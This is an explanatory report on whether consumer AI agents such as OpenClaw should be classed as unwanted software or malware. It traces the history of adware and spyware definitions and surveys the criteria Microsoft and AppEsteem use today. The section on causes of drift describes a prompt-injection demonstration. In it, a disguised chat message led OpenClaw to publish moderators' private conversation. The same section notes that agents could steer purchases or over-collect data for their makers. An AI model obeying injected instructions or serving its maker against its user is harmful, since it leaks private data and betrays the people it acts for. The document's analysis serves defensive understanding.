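# When a consumer AI agent should be classified as unwanted or malicious software

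## What counts as malware, unwanted software and an AI agent?

Malware is software that compromises a user's security, for example by stealing data or giving a stranger control of the machine. Antivirus programs and other endpoint security products, which monitor individual devices, search for malware and remove it. They also deal with less harmful programs that few people would knowingly choose, such as those that fill the screen with advertising, report on a person's browsing or resist removal. Users often install these programs themselves. Over more than twenty years, security companies have developed terms for such software, including "unwanted software", "potentially unwanted application", "adware" and "spyware".

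It is unclear how far those terms apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions with tools such as files, a browser or a command line. People install one to act for them using their own files and accounts, and that access also lets it harm them.

### The names

In a guide for home users, Microsoft describes software as a spectrum from clean apps to malware, with a grey area between. Its Defender antivirus comes with every modern version of Windows, so the company's definitions affect a great many people.

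In the fuller definitions behind that guide, Microsoft describes malware as code that may steal personal information, lock a device until the owner pays a ransom, use it to send spam, or download more malware. Two subtypes are relevant to AI agents: backdoors, which give an attacker remote access to and control of a device, and trojans, which look harmless so that people install them themselves.

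Microsoft classifies software as unwanted if it is not malware but denies the user notice, choice or control. It might hide that it is running, install other programs without permission, alter web pages without consent or obstruct its own removal. "Potentially unwanted application" (PUA) is a weaker label for software that many users would not want. Some companies call this a "potentially unwanted program" (PUP). Microsoft's PUA list includes programs that offer to install unrelated software, pass a user's activity to others for marketing research, or try to evade security products.

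The terms adware, spyware and stalkerware describe what a program does, regardless of how a security company classifies it. Adware shows or inserts advertising, especially without clear notice or an easy way to stop it. Spyware collects or sends information about a user without proper notice and consent. Stalkerware is software that one person installs on another's device to watch them secretly.

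A free program that turns photographs into PDF files is clean if it does nothing else. If its installer also offers another company's browser toolbar, which the user can refuse, Microsoft's definitions make it bundling software, a kind of PUA. If it installs the toolbar without asking, or leaves no straightforward way to uninstall it, it is unwanted software. A version that inserts extra advertisements into the web pages the user visits is adware, and a version that secretly sends a list of those pages to a marketing company is spyware. If a man sets up a copy on his wife's laptop to run out of sight and forward her messages to him, that copy is stalkerware, even though it does what he wants. If the converter copies the user's saved passwords and sends them to a thief, it is malware, specifically a trojan, because the PDF conversion lures people into installing it.

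Real programs seldom fit these categories neatly, and companies draw the boundaries in different places. The security company F-Secure, which uses the classes Clean, Potentially Unwanted, Unwanted and Harmful, classifies both adware and spyware as potentially unwanted. Microsoft's scheme for naming detections puts adware and monitoring tools under unwanted software, has a separate advertising type under potentially unwanted applications (PUA), and counts a type called TrojanSpy as malware. Neither company's list of types includes stalkerware by name; the closest type is "monitoring tool". The label "spyware" is therefore a poor guide to how seriously a company takes a program, and calling a product spyware does not settle its legal or technical status.

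### What a label does to a program

A program's label matters because it determines how security software handles the program. F-Secure's product warns the user about a potentially unwanted application and then lets it run, unless the user has chosen to block such programs. It blocks an unwanted application and moves it to quarantine, an isolated store where it cannot run, though a user who is certain about the program can exempt it from scanning. It blocks and removes a harmful application.

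Microsoft has more levels of response. It may warn users about a program that few people have downloaded because it does not know the program yet, but users can proceed anyway. Defender tries to block malware before it can infect the device. It can also remove unwanted software. NDTV's *Windows Defender to Delete Programs That Scare Users Into Buying Upgrades* describes Microsoft's decision to classify programs that frighten people into paying for upgrades as unwanted software, and its plan for Defender to delete them.

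What Microsoft Defender does with a PUA depends on a setting that many owners have probably never looked at. Microsoft's technical documentation describes three options. In block mode, Defender stops any attempt to download, move, run or install the program, quarantines the file and notifies the user. In audit mode, it only records the detection in a Windows event log. The third option is off. The documentation gives audit mode as the default for an up-to-date Windows 10 or later computer outside Microsoft's business security services, which would mean that on an ordinary home PC the label changes nothing the owner can see. This conflicts with *Potentially unwanted apps are blocked by default*, a Microsoft help page for Windows 10, which says the company switched the protection on for everyone in early August 2021. Microsoft's Edge browser has its own PUA blocking, which is off by default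 according to the technical documentation.

A difference of one step on the scale can therefore determine whether security software deletes a program or only logs it. The software can also apply any of these responses to a harmless program. Security companies call that a false positive, and it is one reason they let users report mistakes and make exceptions.

### The parts of a local agent

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions like a chatbot. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of an email from a colleague. A chatbot can help draft a reply, while an agent can in theory receive the email, work out what the user might want to say and send the reply on its own. A local agent is one that the user has installed on their own device and that acts with the user's permissions, even if its model runs on a remote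 server.

An agent's model interprets a request and chooses what to do, but by itself it only produces output such as text. A controlling program, which developers often call a harness, turns that output into action. Suppose a user asks an agent to add up last year's electricity bills. The controlling program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs an action, such as searching the Documents folder. The controlling program checks that the user's settings allow the search, runs it and returns the results to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until there is a total to report.

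Tools are whatever the controlling program can operate, such as the file system, a browser, an email account or the command line. Permissions limit what these tools can access. Some permissions come from the operating system, which controls access for every program on the machine, and others come from the agent's own settings. Memory is stored information that carries over from one session to the next, so the agent can act in March on something its user mentioned in January. A skill is an add-on of instructions or code that gives the agent a new ability.

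Ordinary programs have some of these powers too. A backup program reads every file on the disk, and a browser may store every password. But a backup program's developers decided in advance what it does with the files, so an analyst who examines one copy can expect others to behave the same way. An agent has comparable access, but the model's output determines how the agent uses it at runtime, based partly on emails and web pages that strangers wrote. Two people with identical copies of an agent may therefore see it do entirely different things.

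### OpenClaw, ChatGPT on the desktop, and agents in the cloud

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that Peter Steinberger developed and first released as Clawdbot; it was also called Moltbot for a time. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) describes it as running on the user's own machine or a dedicated server, connecting to a language model, and keeping its settings and history locally, so that its behaviour persists between sessions. Users often give it access to their files and to the terminal, the window for typing commands directly to the computer. Some give it root privileges, which on Mac and Linux provide control over the whole system. According to Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026), its skills resemble apps or plug-ins, except that OpenClaw itself determines when to use them and how to chain them together,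 so a small mistake over permissions can grow into a serious one.

CrowdStrike sells security software to companies, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger of OpenClaw. By February 2026 it was offering customers a tool that finds OpenClaw across a company's computers, stops it and deletes it along with its settings, but it had not classified OpenClaw as malware. An employer can have its own reasons to object to a program on its machines, and those reasons may not apply to a person who installed OpenClaw at home on purpose.

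The ChatGPT desktop app is a more guarded local agent. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends a mode for most tasks in which the agent can read and edit files in one working folder and run routine commands, but asks before it uses the internet or goes outside the folder. A user can instead switch on "full access", which lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands with a network connection without approval. OpenAI warns in the settings that this significantly raises the risk of data loss, leaks or unexpected behaviour. The agent can also operate other Mac programs through their windows and buttons once the user grants the system permissions for screen recording and accessibility listed in OpenAI's set-up instructions. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes reviewers watching the agent move the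 mouse pointer across the Spotify app to find a playlist and start the music.

An AI browser is a web browser that an agent can operate. OpenAI has retired Atlas, its standalone AI browser, but its desktop app for macOS and Windows has a built-in browser. OpenAI says ChatGPT can work on the page the user has open there after the user approves access to the site. The browser also handles sign-ins and saved passwords, so an agent may be using a bank or email site while logged in as the user.

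The two personal agents that large companies launched in the autumn of 2026, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, run in the cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer inside Meta's systems that also holds the user's data and credentials. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Voorhees (2026), who used a dot for several days, reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that each one has a virtual Linux computer in the cloud. Dots became available to Plus subscribers worldwide in December 2026. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier and starts a refund request once the user approves.

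A remote agent can gain access to its user's computer. A dot starts with no access to its user's own files and apps, but Voorhees could let it use one Mac at a time, only while the ChatGPT app was open there. The dot then has much of the access that a local agent has, although the controlling program runs elsewhere. Antivirus software on the Mac could remove the app that gives the dot access, but not the dot itself, which would keep whatever access it had to the user's online accounts.

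### Three causes of drift

Drift means that an agent's behavior has moved away from what its user wants or would agree to, whatever the cause. It can start with the agent's maker, the model or an outsider.

The maker's commercial aims are the most familiar cause, because they also motivate most adware. A company that earns money from advertising, commissions or data has a reason to build an agent that steers purchases towards its partners or collects more data than the task requires. OpenAI, for example, now has a help section for businesses that run advertising campaigns in ChatGPT. Such an incentive does not prove misconduct, and Meta states that Muse does not share conversations, or the data in its virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems.

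Faults in the model can cause harm that nobody intended. An agent told to free up disk space might delete the only copy of a photo album because the model took it for a duplicate. The maker gains nothing from this, and no attacker is involved.

Attackers often take over an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. CrowdStrike demonstrated this on a test server for the chat service Discord, where OpenClaw was answering newcomers' questions. A message in a public channel, disguised as a memory test, contained a request for the latest message from the other channels, and OpenClaw published the moderators' private conversation. Attackers can also send commands straight to a copy of OpenClaw that its owner has left open to the internet, or tamper with the tools and add-ons an agent relies on.

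An agent that uploads a folder of tax documents to an unfamiliar address may be collecting data for its maker, misreading a request for a backup or following an attacker's instructions. These cases can look identical from the outside, and the user's loss may be the same, but the remedies differ. Blocking the product makes sense if its maker designed the upload, while if an attacker caused it, the maker may need to fix a weakness in the agent.

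### The user said yes

Consumer AI agents are hard to classify because users choose to install them and give them wide permissions. Older unwanted programs often came bundled with other software or concealed what they would do, whereas users seek out OpenClaw. Judged by access alone, OpenClaw resembles a backdoor as soon as it is installed, even though it is doing what the user wants.

Security companies have faced a milder form of this problem. F-Secure's example of a potentially unwanted application is a network monitor, which is useful to the administrator who installs it on an office computer but unwelcome to the employee who works there. With an agent, the same person can welcome one use of the software and object to another. A user who asks her agent to find an invoice in her email and forward it to her accountant does not want it to forward the rest of her email to a stranger, but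 the same permission allows both.

Consent does not excuse everything a program does, since the victim of a trojan also chose to install it. Consent counts only as far as the person understood what they were agreeing to. Informed consent requires a clear explanation of what will happen and what the risks are, with a real option to decline. The maker of an agent cannot fully give that explanation, because the model will choose its actions later, in response to material that neither maker nor user has seen. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Goldman that most average users are unlikely to understand the security problems fully, and that the access that makes these agents interesting also makes them dangerous. Someone who gives an agent full access allows it to delete any file on the computer, but has not agreed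 to lose the family photographs. A security product that checks only whether the agent had permission will not flag the deletion.

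## How did adware and spyware come to be treated as unwanted?

Around 1999, makers of free Windows programs began to fund them by bundling advertising software into the same download. Antivirus companies were used to viruses, which infect a computer without the user's agreement, but users often have a choice about whether to install spyware, as Good and colleagues noted in *Stopping spyware at the gate* (2005). In 2000, a student named Patrick Kolla wrote one of the first removal tools, a small program that targeted two early advertising components, Aureate/Radiate and Conducent TimeSink. He developed it into the anti-spyware program Spybot – Search & Destroy.

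Adware makers responded to such tools by saying that their users had agreed to the software. Much of the argument over the next ten years was about whether users had agreed and how much their agreement excused.

### Gator, BonziBuddy and 180solutions

Gator was a free form-filler that remembered a user's passwords and address and entered them on web pages. Its maker, which renamed itself Claria in 2003, earned money from bundled software that tracked the sites a person visited and opened matching pop-up advertisements, so someone reading one shop's website might get a pop-up for a rival. Gator did the job people had installed it for, but critics objected to the tracking and pop-ups that funded it.

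BonziBuddy, released in 1999, was a talking desktop assistant that told jokes, sang songs and managed downloads. Critics said it also kept resetting the browser's home page to bonzi.com without permission, installed a toolbar, showed advertisements and collected information about its user. In 2002 an article for Consumer Reports WebWatch described it as spyware containing a backdoor trojan. The antivirus companies Trend Micro and Symantec classified it as adware. Bonzi Software discontinued it in 2004, after lawsuits and a fine, and issued a final update without the offending features.

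Of the three products, BonziBuddy is the closest precedent for a consumer AI agent, because people installed it as a helper with a name and a personality. The serious complaints were about what it did to the browser and with personal data, and its makers could remove those features while keeping the gorilla character. Unlike an agent, BonziBuddy did only what its makers had programmed it to do.

180solutions, which became Zango in 2006, gave away games and videos to people who accepted software that opened advertisers' pages as they browsed. In November 2005 it sued Zone Labs, a security company that had rated its software a high security risk. MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Issues Final Guidelines* reports that adware companies had by then accused security companies of defaming them and of removing programs that users might want. Adware's opponents replied that many people had downloaded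 it inadvertently, and that some copies had installed themselves through security holes.

The adware companies had some support in court. When the removals firm U-Haul sued WhenU, another pop-up company, a US judge ruled for WhenU in 2003, writing that "the computer user consented to this detour" by downloading WhenU's software. WhenU's chief executive, Avi Naider, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2004 that the consumer always received notice during installation. PC Matic's *Eighty-Seven Percent of WhenU Users Are Unaware They Are Using It* (2004) contrasted both statements with the finding in its title. PC Matic sells software for cleaning up and protecting PCs, so it was not neutral. But its figure and Naider's statement could both be true, because people can click past a notice without taking it in.

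### From a list of bad practices to a risk model

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, began a campaign against spyware in November 2003. CDT (2004) told Congress that it had received more than 300 accounts of problems by the following March, but it also reported that spyware was hard to define. The programs ranged from ones that gave users good notice and control to outright fraud.

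CDT then gathered companies and public interest groups to agree on what was clearly wrong. The resulting Consumer Software Working Group produced *Examples of Unfair, Deceptive or Devious Practices Involving Software*, a list of short scenarios. In one, a user clicks "no" to a download and the program installs anyway. In another, the same window keeps returning until the user gives in and clicks "yes". A search toolbar secretly scans the computer for personal information unrelated to searching, and an uninstalled program leaves behind a component that downloads the rest again. Claria and WhenU both signed the list, as did Sharman Networks, the company behind the file-sharing program Kazaa. They could sign because the group condemned particular conduct, not the advertising software business itself. The group added that automatic installation, tracking and sometimes even resistance to removal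 could benefit consumers, given proper notice, consent and control.

In 2005 CDT convened a more formal body, the Anti-Spyware Coalition, whose members included Microsoft, AOL, Yahoo, McAfee and the anti-spyware company Lavasoft. It published a draft definition in July, received more than 400 public comments and settled the text in October. The Register (2005) reported the final version. Spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies were those that someone deployed without appropriate user consent, or in ways that impaired the user's control over any of the following:

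- material changes affecting the user's experience, privacy or security
- the use of the computer's resources, including which programs were on it
- the collection, use and distribution of personal or other sensitive information

This definition did not specify how much consent was appropriate or how much impairment was too much. The coalition dealt with those questions in a separate "risk model", which it published in draft with the definition and in final form in January 2006. The model's risk factors were behaviours that raised concern, each weighted high, medium or low. Its consent factors, which lowered concern, were signs that the user had been able to understand and control the behaviour.

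Suppose an analyst is examining a free weather program that shows pop-ups. The model rates a pop-up as low risk if it clearly names the program it comes from, medium risk if it reveals its source only indirectly, through a label, and high risk if it has no attribution. The analyst also checks how the advertising component reached the computer. According to MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Pushes Guidelines*, it is strong evidence of consent if the user actively chose the component, but weak evidence if the licence agreement merely mentioned it. Easy removal also counts in the program's favour. BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* gives further examples from the draft, which rated intercepting email as high risk, changing the browser's home page as medium, and collecting data through cookies as low.

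The coalition gave no formula for combining the factors, and security companies made their own. Lavasoft's *TAI Analysis Criteria*, for instance, use a points system that assigns 0.8 of a point for each medium-level incident. Sean Sundwall of 180solutions told MediaPost that the model's boundaries were sensible, but that security companies had so much latitude in applying it that it was meaningless. CDT's spokesman, David McGuire, replied that the coalition did not want to make all anti-spyware products alike. Sundwall had a point, since two careful companies could apply the model to the same program and reach opposite verdicts. But with an exact threshold, adware makers would have known how much they could get away with.

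### Why the coalition did not ban technologies

The coalition avoided making a list of forbidden technologies, partly because the same technology could help or harm. BetaNews reported that the coalition's draft risk model listed beneficial uses, including tracking that personalises a service, advertising that pays for a free product, monitoring tools for parents and remote control for technical support. A list of forbidden technologies would have been simpler to apply, but banning remote control to stop thieves would also have banned it for technical support.

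Critics warned that makers of unwanted software would design around any fixed definition and then claim their products were acceptable. The Anti-Spyware Coalition agreed that this was a concern and said it had made its definition flexible enough to prevent it. Benjamin Edelman, a spyware researcher at Harvard, raised the same concern about legislation in 2008, when he told a Senate committee that narrow definitions would let offenders escape liability by adopting new techniques (Route Fifty, *Spyware bill should focus on behavior, not technology, experts say*, 2008).

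The coalition also considered consent alongside behaviour because this left the final judgment to the user. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Policy Post 13.2*, from February 2007, calls this a key tenet of the definition, since people might reject a behaviour in one program and accept it in another that offered them enough in return. The coalition's best-practice document of that year therefore counted "real value" to the user as a consent factor, together with clear notice, control, security and a means of redress. Counting value towards consent is generous to software makers, because a user can find a form-filler very useful and still not know that it reports on their browsing.

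### StopBadware's firmer rules

Academics at Harvard and Oxford started the StopBadware project in 2006, and its participants included Consumer Reports WebWatch. The project published rules that left less room for balancing. Its *Software Guidelines*, as they stood in September 2007, classed an application as "badware" if it acted deceptively or irreversibly. An application was also badware if it did something potentially objectionable without first disclosing this prominently in plain language and then getting the user's affirmative consent to that particular behaviour. The maker had to disclose the behaviour separately from the licence agreement as well as in it, for example on an installation screen, in a form that a typical internet user would read and understand.

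Under StopBadware's rules, users could consent to a new toolbar, a changed home page, a reasonable number of pop-ups or the transmission of personal data, but not to attacks on other computers, wholesale recording of keystrokes, changes to parts of the operating system, or "complete remote control". The coalition, however, had listed remote support as a legitimate use. Read literally, StopBadware's rule on remote control would have prohibited ordinary help-desk tools.

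Under the guidelines, an automatic update could also fix an application but could not substantially change what it did unless the user agreed again, so a maker could not get consent for a harmless version and add tracking later. In 2007 StopBadware listed Kazaa as badware, although Kazaa's publisher had signed the working group's list of bad practices three years earlier. By then the pop-up business was shrinking. Claria had left it in 2006, and Zango, which had settled with US regulators and lost a suit against the antivirus company Kaspersky, closed in 2009.

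### What people understood when they clicked "I agree"

The coalition and StopBadware both assumed that a good enough notice would produce real consent. Nathaniel Good and colleagues first tested this in 2005 with 31 participants, and found that notice alone might not be enough to affect decisions to install. Participants understood little of the licence agreements and did not want to read long ones. The legal scholar Eric Goldman argued in *Study on User Consent and Spyware* (2005) that these findings, if correct, destroyed many of the assumptions that regulators and anti-spyware advocates made about consumers.

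The second, larger study, *Noticing Notice* (Good, Grossklags and colleagues, 2007), analysed the choices of 222 people, almost all aged 25 or under. The researchers recruited them through a university and paid them $20 each. Every participant went through realistic installations of a weather program, a browser toolbar and a file-sharing program, all based on real products with the brand names removed. One group saw only the usual long licence. A second also saw a short summary of its main terms before installing, and a third saw the same summary immediately afterwards, with a chance to uninstall.

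Later the researchers showed everyone the short summaries and asked whether they would install each program. If someone had installed a program but now said they would not, the researchers counted that as regret.

| Program | Licence only | Summary before installing | Summary after installing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather program | 70% installed; 98% of them regretted it | 29% installed; 70% regretted it | 23% kept it; 78% regretted it |
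| Browser toolbar | 91% installed; 38% regretted it | 72% installed; 18% regretted it | 68% kept it; 13% regretted it |
| File-sharing program | 86% installed; 82% regretted it | 31% installed; 67% regretted it | 24% kept it; 53% regretted it |

Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of each group that ended up with a program they did not want. For the weather program, this was about 69% with the licence alone and about 20% when a summary of a few lines came first. Even with the summary, most of those who installed the program regretted it.

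The group that saw the summary afterwards provides the clearest evidence against relying on licences. Just over half of its members backed out of the weather program at the final warning, and 59% backed out of the file-sharing program, even though they had all passed the full licence a few screens earlier and the summary contained only information from that licence. Just 1.4% of participants said they read such agreements often and thoroughly. Even the short summary worked only on people who stopped to look at it. When it appeared before installation of the weather program, people who declined spent an average of 59 seconds on that screen, and those who went ahead spent 3.4 seconds.

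The participants were students in a laboratory whose own computers were not at risk, so the exact percentages may not apply to people at home. The measure of regret also depends on how the researchers worded the summaries. But Grossklags and Good (2007), in *Empirical studies on software notices to inform policy makers and usability designers*, studied the licences of 50 popular programs and observed 64 users installing software, and similarly concluded that notice and consent were not being achieved. The results support StopBadware's demand for disclosure outside the licence, but not a warning for everything, which Good and colleagues thought would make people ignore notices where the risk was greatest.

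### Stalkerware and the wrong person's consent

The person who installed adware was usually the one who then had to deal with the pop-ups. With stalkerware, one person installs the software to monitor another. A man who puts a monitoring app on his partner's phone may have read the full description and bought the app because of what the description said. Better notices would not protect her, because she never sees them. This problem was familiar well before smartphones were common. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2008), told the Senate that individuals could deploy spyware against each other, and in the same testimony criticised notice and consent as inadequate protection.

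The 2005 definition could cover such an app only if an analyst took "the user" to mean the person carrying the phone. If the analyst took it to mean the buyer, the user had consented. Many security products gave these apps ambiguous labels. Kaspersky, for example, reported commercial monitoring programs as "not-a-virus", which gave a frightened person little indication that someone was reading their messages. In April 2019, after Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had pressed antivirus companies to take these apps seriously, Kaspersky introduced a specific privacy alert for them.

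That November, security companies and organisations that help victims of domestic violence founded the Coalition Against Stalkerware, which gave the industry a common definition of stalkerware. The coalition's *Information for tech companies* defines it as software, sold or given directly to individuals, that lets a remote user monitor another person's device without that person's consent and without explicit, persistent notification, in a way that may facilitate abuse. Under this definition, an analyst does not have to prove that any particular buyer is an abuser. The coalition also rejects the defence that whoever installed the software needed to have the phone in hand, unlock it or know the password, because it holds that access to a device does not show that its user consented.

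The change gave security companies a reason to warn the person using the device even when the person who installed the app wanted it there. AppEsteem, which certifies consumer apps and is a partner in the Coalition Against Stalkerware, calls stalkerware "a very dangerous flavor of unwanted software" rather than malware. Stalkerware remains in use despite detection. The coalition has reported that it is not declining and that it affected nearly 30,000 people worldwide. Removing stalkerware automatically, as security software usually does with dangerous programs, can also put a victim in more danger, because the abuser may notice that the app has stopped sending data.

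## What criteria do security companies use today?

The Anti-Spyware Coalition left the details to individual companies. Microsoft, Google and Malwarebytes now publish their own criteria, while AppEsteem has far more detailed rules and a public list of apps that break them.

### Microsoft's categories

Microsoft's first category is unknown software, meaning rarely downloaded programs that trigger a warning. Microsoft treats the warning as an early alert because new malware usually isn't identified until some time after its release. Once Microsoft has gathered enough data, it either finds no threat or moves the program into another category.

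Microsoft's next category is malware, which it divides into fourteen types. Some are named for the harm they do, such as ransomware and password stealers. Others play a part in a larger attack. For example, a downloader fetches more malware from the internet, while a dropper carries it inside its own files. A trojan clicker automatically clicks buttons on websites or in applications, which can skew an online poll or install programs. Microsoft describes malware in general as intended to trick, cheat or defraud people, but an analyst can apply most of the fourteen definitions without knowing who wrote a program or why.

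Microsoft's rules on unwanted software have four main parts. The first, lack of choice, covers programs that keep people uninformed or pressure them. A program must give prominent notice of what it does and show clearly when it is active. It must not bypass the consent dialogs of the browser or operating system, or make alarming claims about a computer's health and then charge to fix the supposed problems. Software that stores or transmits a user's activities needs notice and consent, and it should not include an option to hide this activity. A monitoring app with an optional stealth mode therefore breaks the rule even if the customer never turns it on.

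Microsoft's criteria on lack of control require that users be able to start a program, stop it and withdraw any authorisation they gave it. Most of the examples involve browsers. A program must not open browser windows without authorisation, block access to browser settings, or redirect web traffic without notice and consent. A program that changes how someone browses must do so through the browser's own extension system, and it should not modify a browser that has no such system.

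The rules on installation and removal require programs to get the user's consent before installing and to be easy to uninstall through standard Windows features such as Add or Remove Programs. Confusing pop-ups during removal and bundling of other unwanted software count against a program.

Microsoft's advertising rules are unusually concrete. Every advertisement must have an obvious way to close it, and closing it must not open another. It must also name the program that displayed it, and the user must be able to uninstall the program under that name. In the coalition's risk model, a pop-up that didn't name its program was only one risk factor among many.

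The boundary between unwanted software and malware has moved. In a post from around 2018, Microsoft counted unwanted software as a type of malware. Microsoft now lists the two separately, but it still states in its criteria that Defender's detection data identifies software that meets them "as malware".

The next category is tampering software, which lowers the security of a device. It may switch off antivirus protection, block security updates, misuse the firewall or make unauthorised changes to the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The category includes tools that weaken security indirectly, and software can meet the definition even if nobody deceived the user.

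### Potentially unwanted at work, acceptable at home

Microsoft's next category is the potentially unwanted application (PUA), and Microsoft states that "PUAs aren't considered malware". One of its seven types, advertising software, overlaps with the rules on unwanted software. A program that inserts advertisements into web pages is a PUA, and if it does so without the user's consent, it also breaks the rule against manipulating web pages.

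Two of the types apply only in enterprises: torrent software, which shares files directly between users' computers, and cryptomining software, which uses a computer's processing power to earn cryptocurrency. The same mining program is therefore a PUA on an office computer but not on a home PC. In the 2018 post, Microsoft said it was concerned because it had noticed more legitimate miners on company networks, where they used up computing resources and might not be authorised. At that time it listed both types without the enterprise restriction.

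A mining program's code is the same on a home computer and an office computer, but the right to decide how the machine uses its resources belongs to the user at home and to the employer at work. An employee who mines on an office computer uses electricity the employer pays for, while a home user normally pays for their own. A miner that secretly installed itself on a home computer would still break the rules on unwanted software.

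Microsoft can also classify a program as a PUA for poor industry reputation, which depends on detections by security companies Microsoft trusts rather than on the program's behaviour. This lets Microsoft draw on other analysts' work, but it can also spread their mistakes. AppEsteem warns developers that one company's detection tends to spread to others through shared intelligence, and that persuading each company in turn to remove its detection can take months.

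The last category is vulnerable software, which has flaws that attackers could exploit. Microsoft notes that these flaws may come from unintentional coding errors. It singles out device drivers, the programs Windows uses to operate hardware, because an attacker who exploits a faulty one can take actions that Windows forbids to ordinary programs.

### How AppEsteem's list reaches antivirus products

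AppEsteem's *ACR Compliance Skill for AI Coding Tools, and the complete ACR reference* contained 131 numbered Application Compliance Requirements (ACRs) in August 2026. Breaking any of the 57 requirements at "Deceptor level" can put an app on AppEsteem's public list of Deceptors. The other 74 apply only to makers who want AppEsteem's certification. Each requirement has a stated purpose, which takes priority where the wording is ambiguous, and many have notes for AppEsteem's testers.

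AppEsteem publishes two free data feeds, one of Deceptors and one of certified apps, which antivirus companies can build into their products. It then tests whether they have done so. AppEsteem's *UwS Handling Certification Test Plan for 2025* (2025) called for test runs twice a week, with each antivirus product on its default settings ("UwS" means unwanted software). To pass, a product had to miss fewer than 5% of the Deceptors and wrongly block fewer than 5% of the certified apps, with some leeway for small samples. AppEsteem calls this an open-book test because every sample is already in its feeds. A good result therefore shows that a company uses AppEsteem's lists, but it is weak evidence of how well the company's product finds unwanted software on its own.

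The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) is the industry body that sets standards for testing security products. Its *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2025 (series)* (2025) lists 25 companies whose products were tested, including Microsoft, Malwarebytes, Kaspersky and Norton. An antivirus company can have a test result set aside if its own policies do not cover the behaviour in question. However, its policies must support at least 90% of the Deceptor-level requirements for it to earn AppEsteem's certificate.

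A place on the Deceptor list can be more serious than an ordinary PUA label. AppEsteem tells developers that security products may block or remove a listed app without asking the user. But AppEsteem cannot block apps itself, so it relies on antivirus companies to enforce its rules. It aims to have antivirus products on at least 60% of consumer PCs enforce each new Deceptor-level rule. Several antivirus companies do not enforce its rules on bundled offers, and AppEsteem says these companies use bundlers to distribute their own products.

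AppEsteem earns its money by selling certification to software makers, and it acknowledges in its test plan that effective blocking of Deceptors makes certification more valuable. In 2024 the Clean Software Alliance, a trade group, accused it of a pay-to-play scheme and objected that its founder, Dennis Batchelder, was also chief executive of AMTSO. AppEsteem replied that customers could not pay to escape the rules, and that the test was its own, though it followed AMTSO's standards. It also pointed out that the alliance's chief executive was the chief legal officer of Rise, a company whose bundled offers had led AppEsteem to list apps as Deceptors.

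### Five rules applied to one app

Suppose a free video player makes money by sharing part of its user's internet connection with a residential proxy network. Such a network passes its customers' traffic through other people's home connections, so the traffic appears to come from those homes. Businesses use these networks to collect data from websites, among other things. AppEsteem accepts connection sharing as a legitimate way to fund an app, but five of its Deceptor-level requirements limit how the video player can do it.

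ACR-006 requires the maker to disclose how the app makes money as clearly as it advertises the app's benefits. The disclosure must appear in the installer and in any offers. Putting it only in the licence or privacy policy is not enough. Good and colleagues drew the same lesson from their experiments with software notices.

AppEsteem's ACR-007 covers anything that lowers a computer's security below its normal level. Examples include proxies that borrow the user's network, cryptocurrency miners, and tools that record the keyboard or screen. The maker must first notify everyone affected and get their informed consent. The request must also explain how the app reduces the risks and offer simple "Accept" and "Decline" options. In 2026 AppEsteem relaxed its rules so that a notice on the download page can replace some consent in the installer, but *Thanks to Edge and Chrome, our ACRs now allow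 landing-page-only, opt-out consent* excludes borrowing software, such as these proxies, from the change.

An app that needs a user's consent must ask for it itself. AppEsteem gives the example of an offer for the Opera browser that appeared while people were installing another program, Recuva. Under the small print, accepting the offer also counted as permission to make Opera the default browser. In AppEsteem's view, Opera had to ask the user for that permission itself.

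ACR-043 requires the maker to disclose everything it installs, including components from other companies and those that are switched off at first. The video player's maker would break this rule if it disclosed the proxy component only when activating it months after installation.

ACR-047 is AppEsteem's "No means no" rule. If the user declines to share their connection, the player must not mislead them into accepting later, and AppEsteem tells makers not to repeat the offer. The rule applies only to explicit refusals, so the player may repeat an offer the user ignored.

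ACR-048 prohibits hiding or limiting the ways to close, disable or uninstall an app. Testers look for background services that the user cannot turn off and apps that keep running after the user exits them. A player that borrows a user's connection must let the user stop this immediately.

Several other Deceptor-level requirements concern an app's access to the computer and what it does in its user's name:

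- ACR-050 limits an app to the minimum permissions it needs for what it offers, and makers may not "reserve" permissions for future features.
- ACR-084 prohibits an app from disguising its presence or concealing whether it is active.
- ACR-086 requires openness with every affected person about how an app records their activities and who receives the data. On a monitored computer this includes the person being watched, as well as the buyer.
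- ACR-089 rules out sending spam, making calls or clicking on links automatically or unexpectedly. AppEsteem also tells makers to avoid actions that the user would not want.
- ACR-110 applies to apps that alter what other apps display. They must not take over someone else's income, for example by replacing the links that earn a website a commission.

### ACR-015 and the duty to prevent misuse

The video player could follow all these rules and still put its user at risk. If the proxy network sells access to anyone who pays, a criminal can route an attack through the user's home internet connection. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* warns that criminals use such connections to hide their identities and locations. ACR-015, a Deceptor-level requirement that took effect on 1 October 2026, makes the maker responsible for preventing this kind of abuse.

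The requirement has two parts. First, an app must protect against abuse, takeover and misuse of its capabilities. AppEsteem advises makers to put controls on misuse and make sure that the app cannot become part of a botnet, a group of computers that an attacker controls remotely. Makers should also watch for publicly recorded security flaws (CVEs) in the app and its components, and should not "willfully disregard" them.

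Second, a maker must honour the spirit of what it claims or implies about how its app protects the user's data and system. If a maker advertises an app as a private photo vault but leaves the photos on an unprotected server, it has broken an implied promise, even if the licence never mentioned encryption. AppEsteem also expects makers to monitor public tests of their apps' safety, to check that they are meeting their implied responsibilities.

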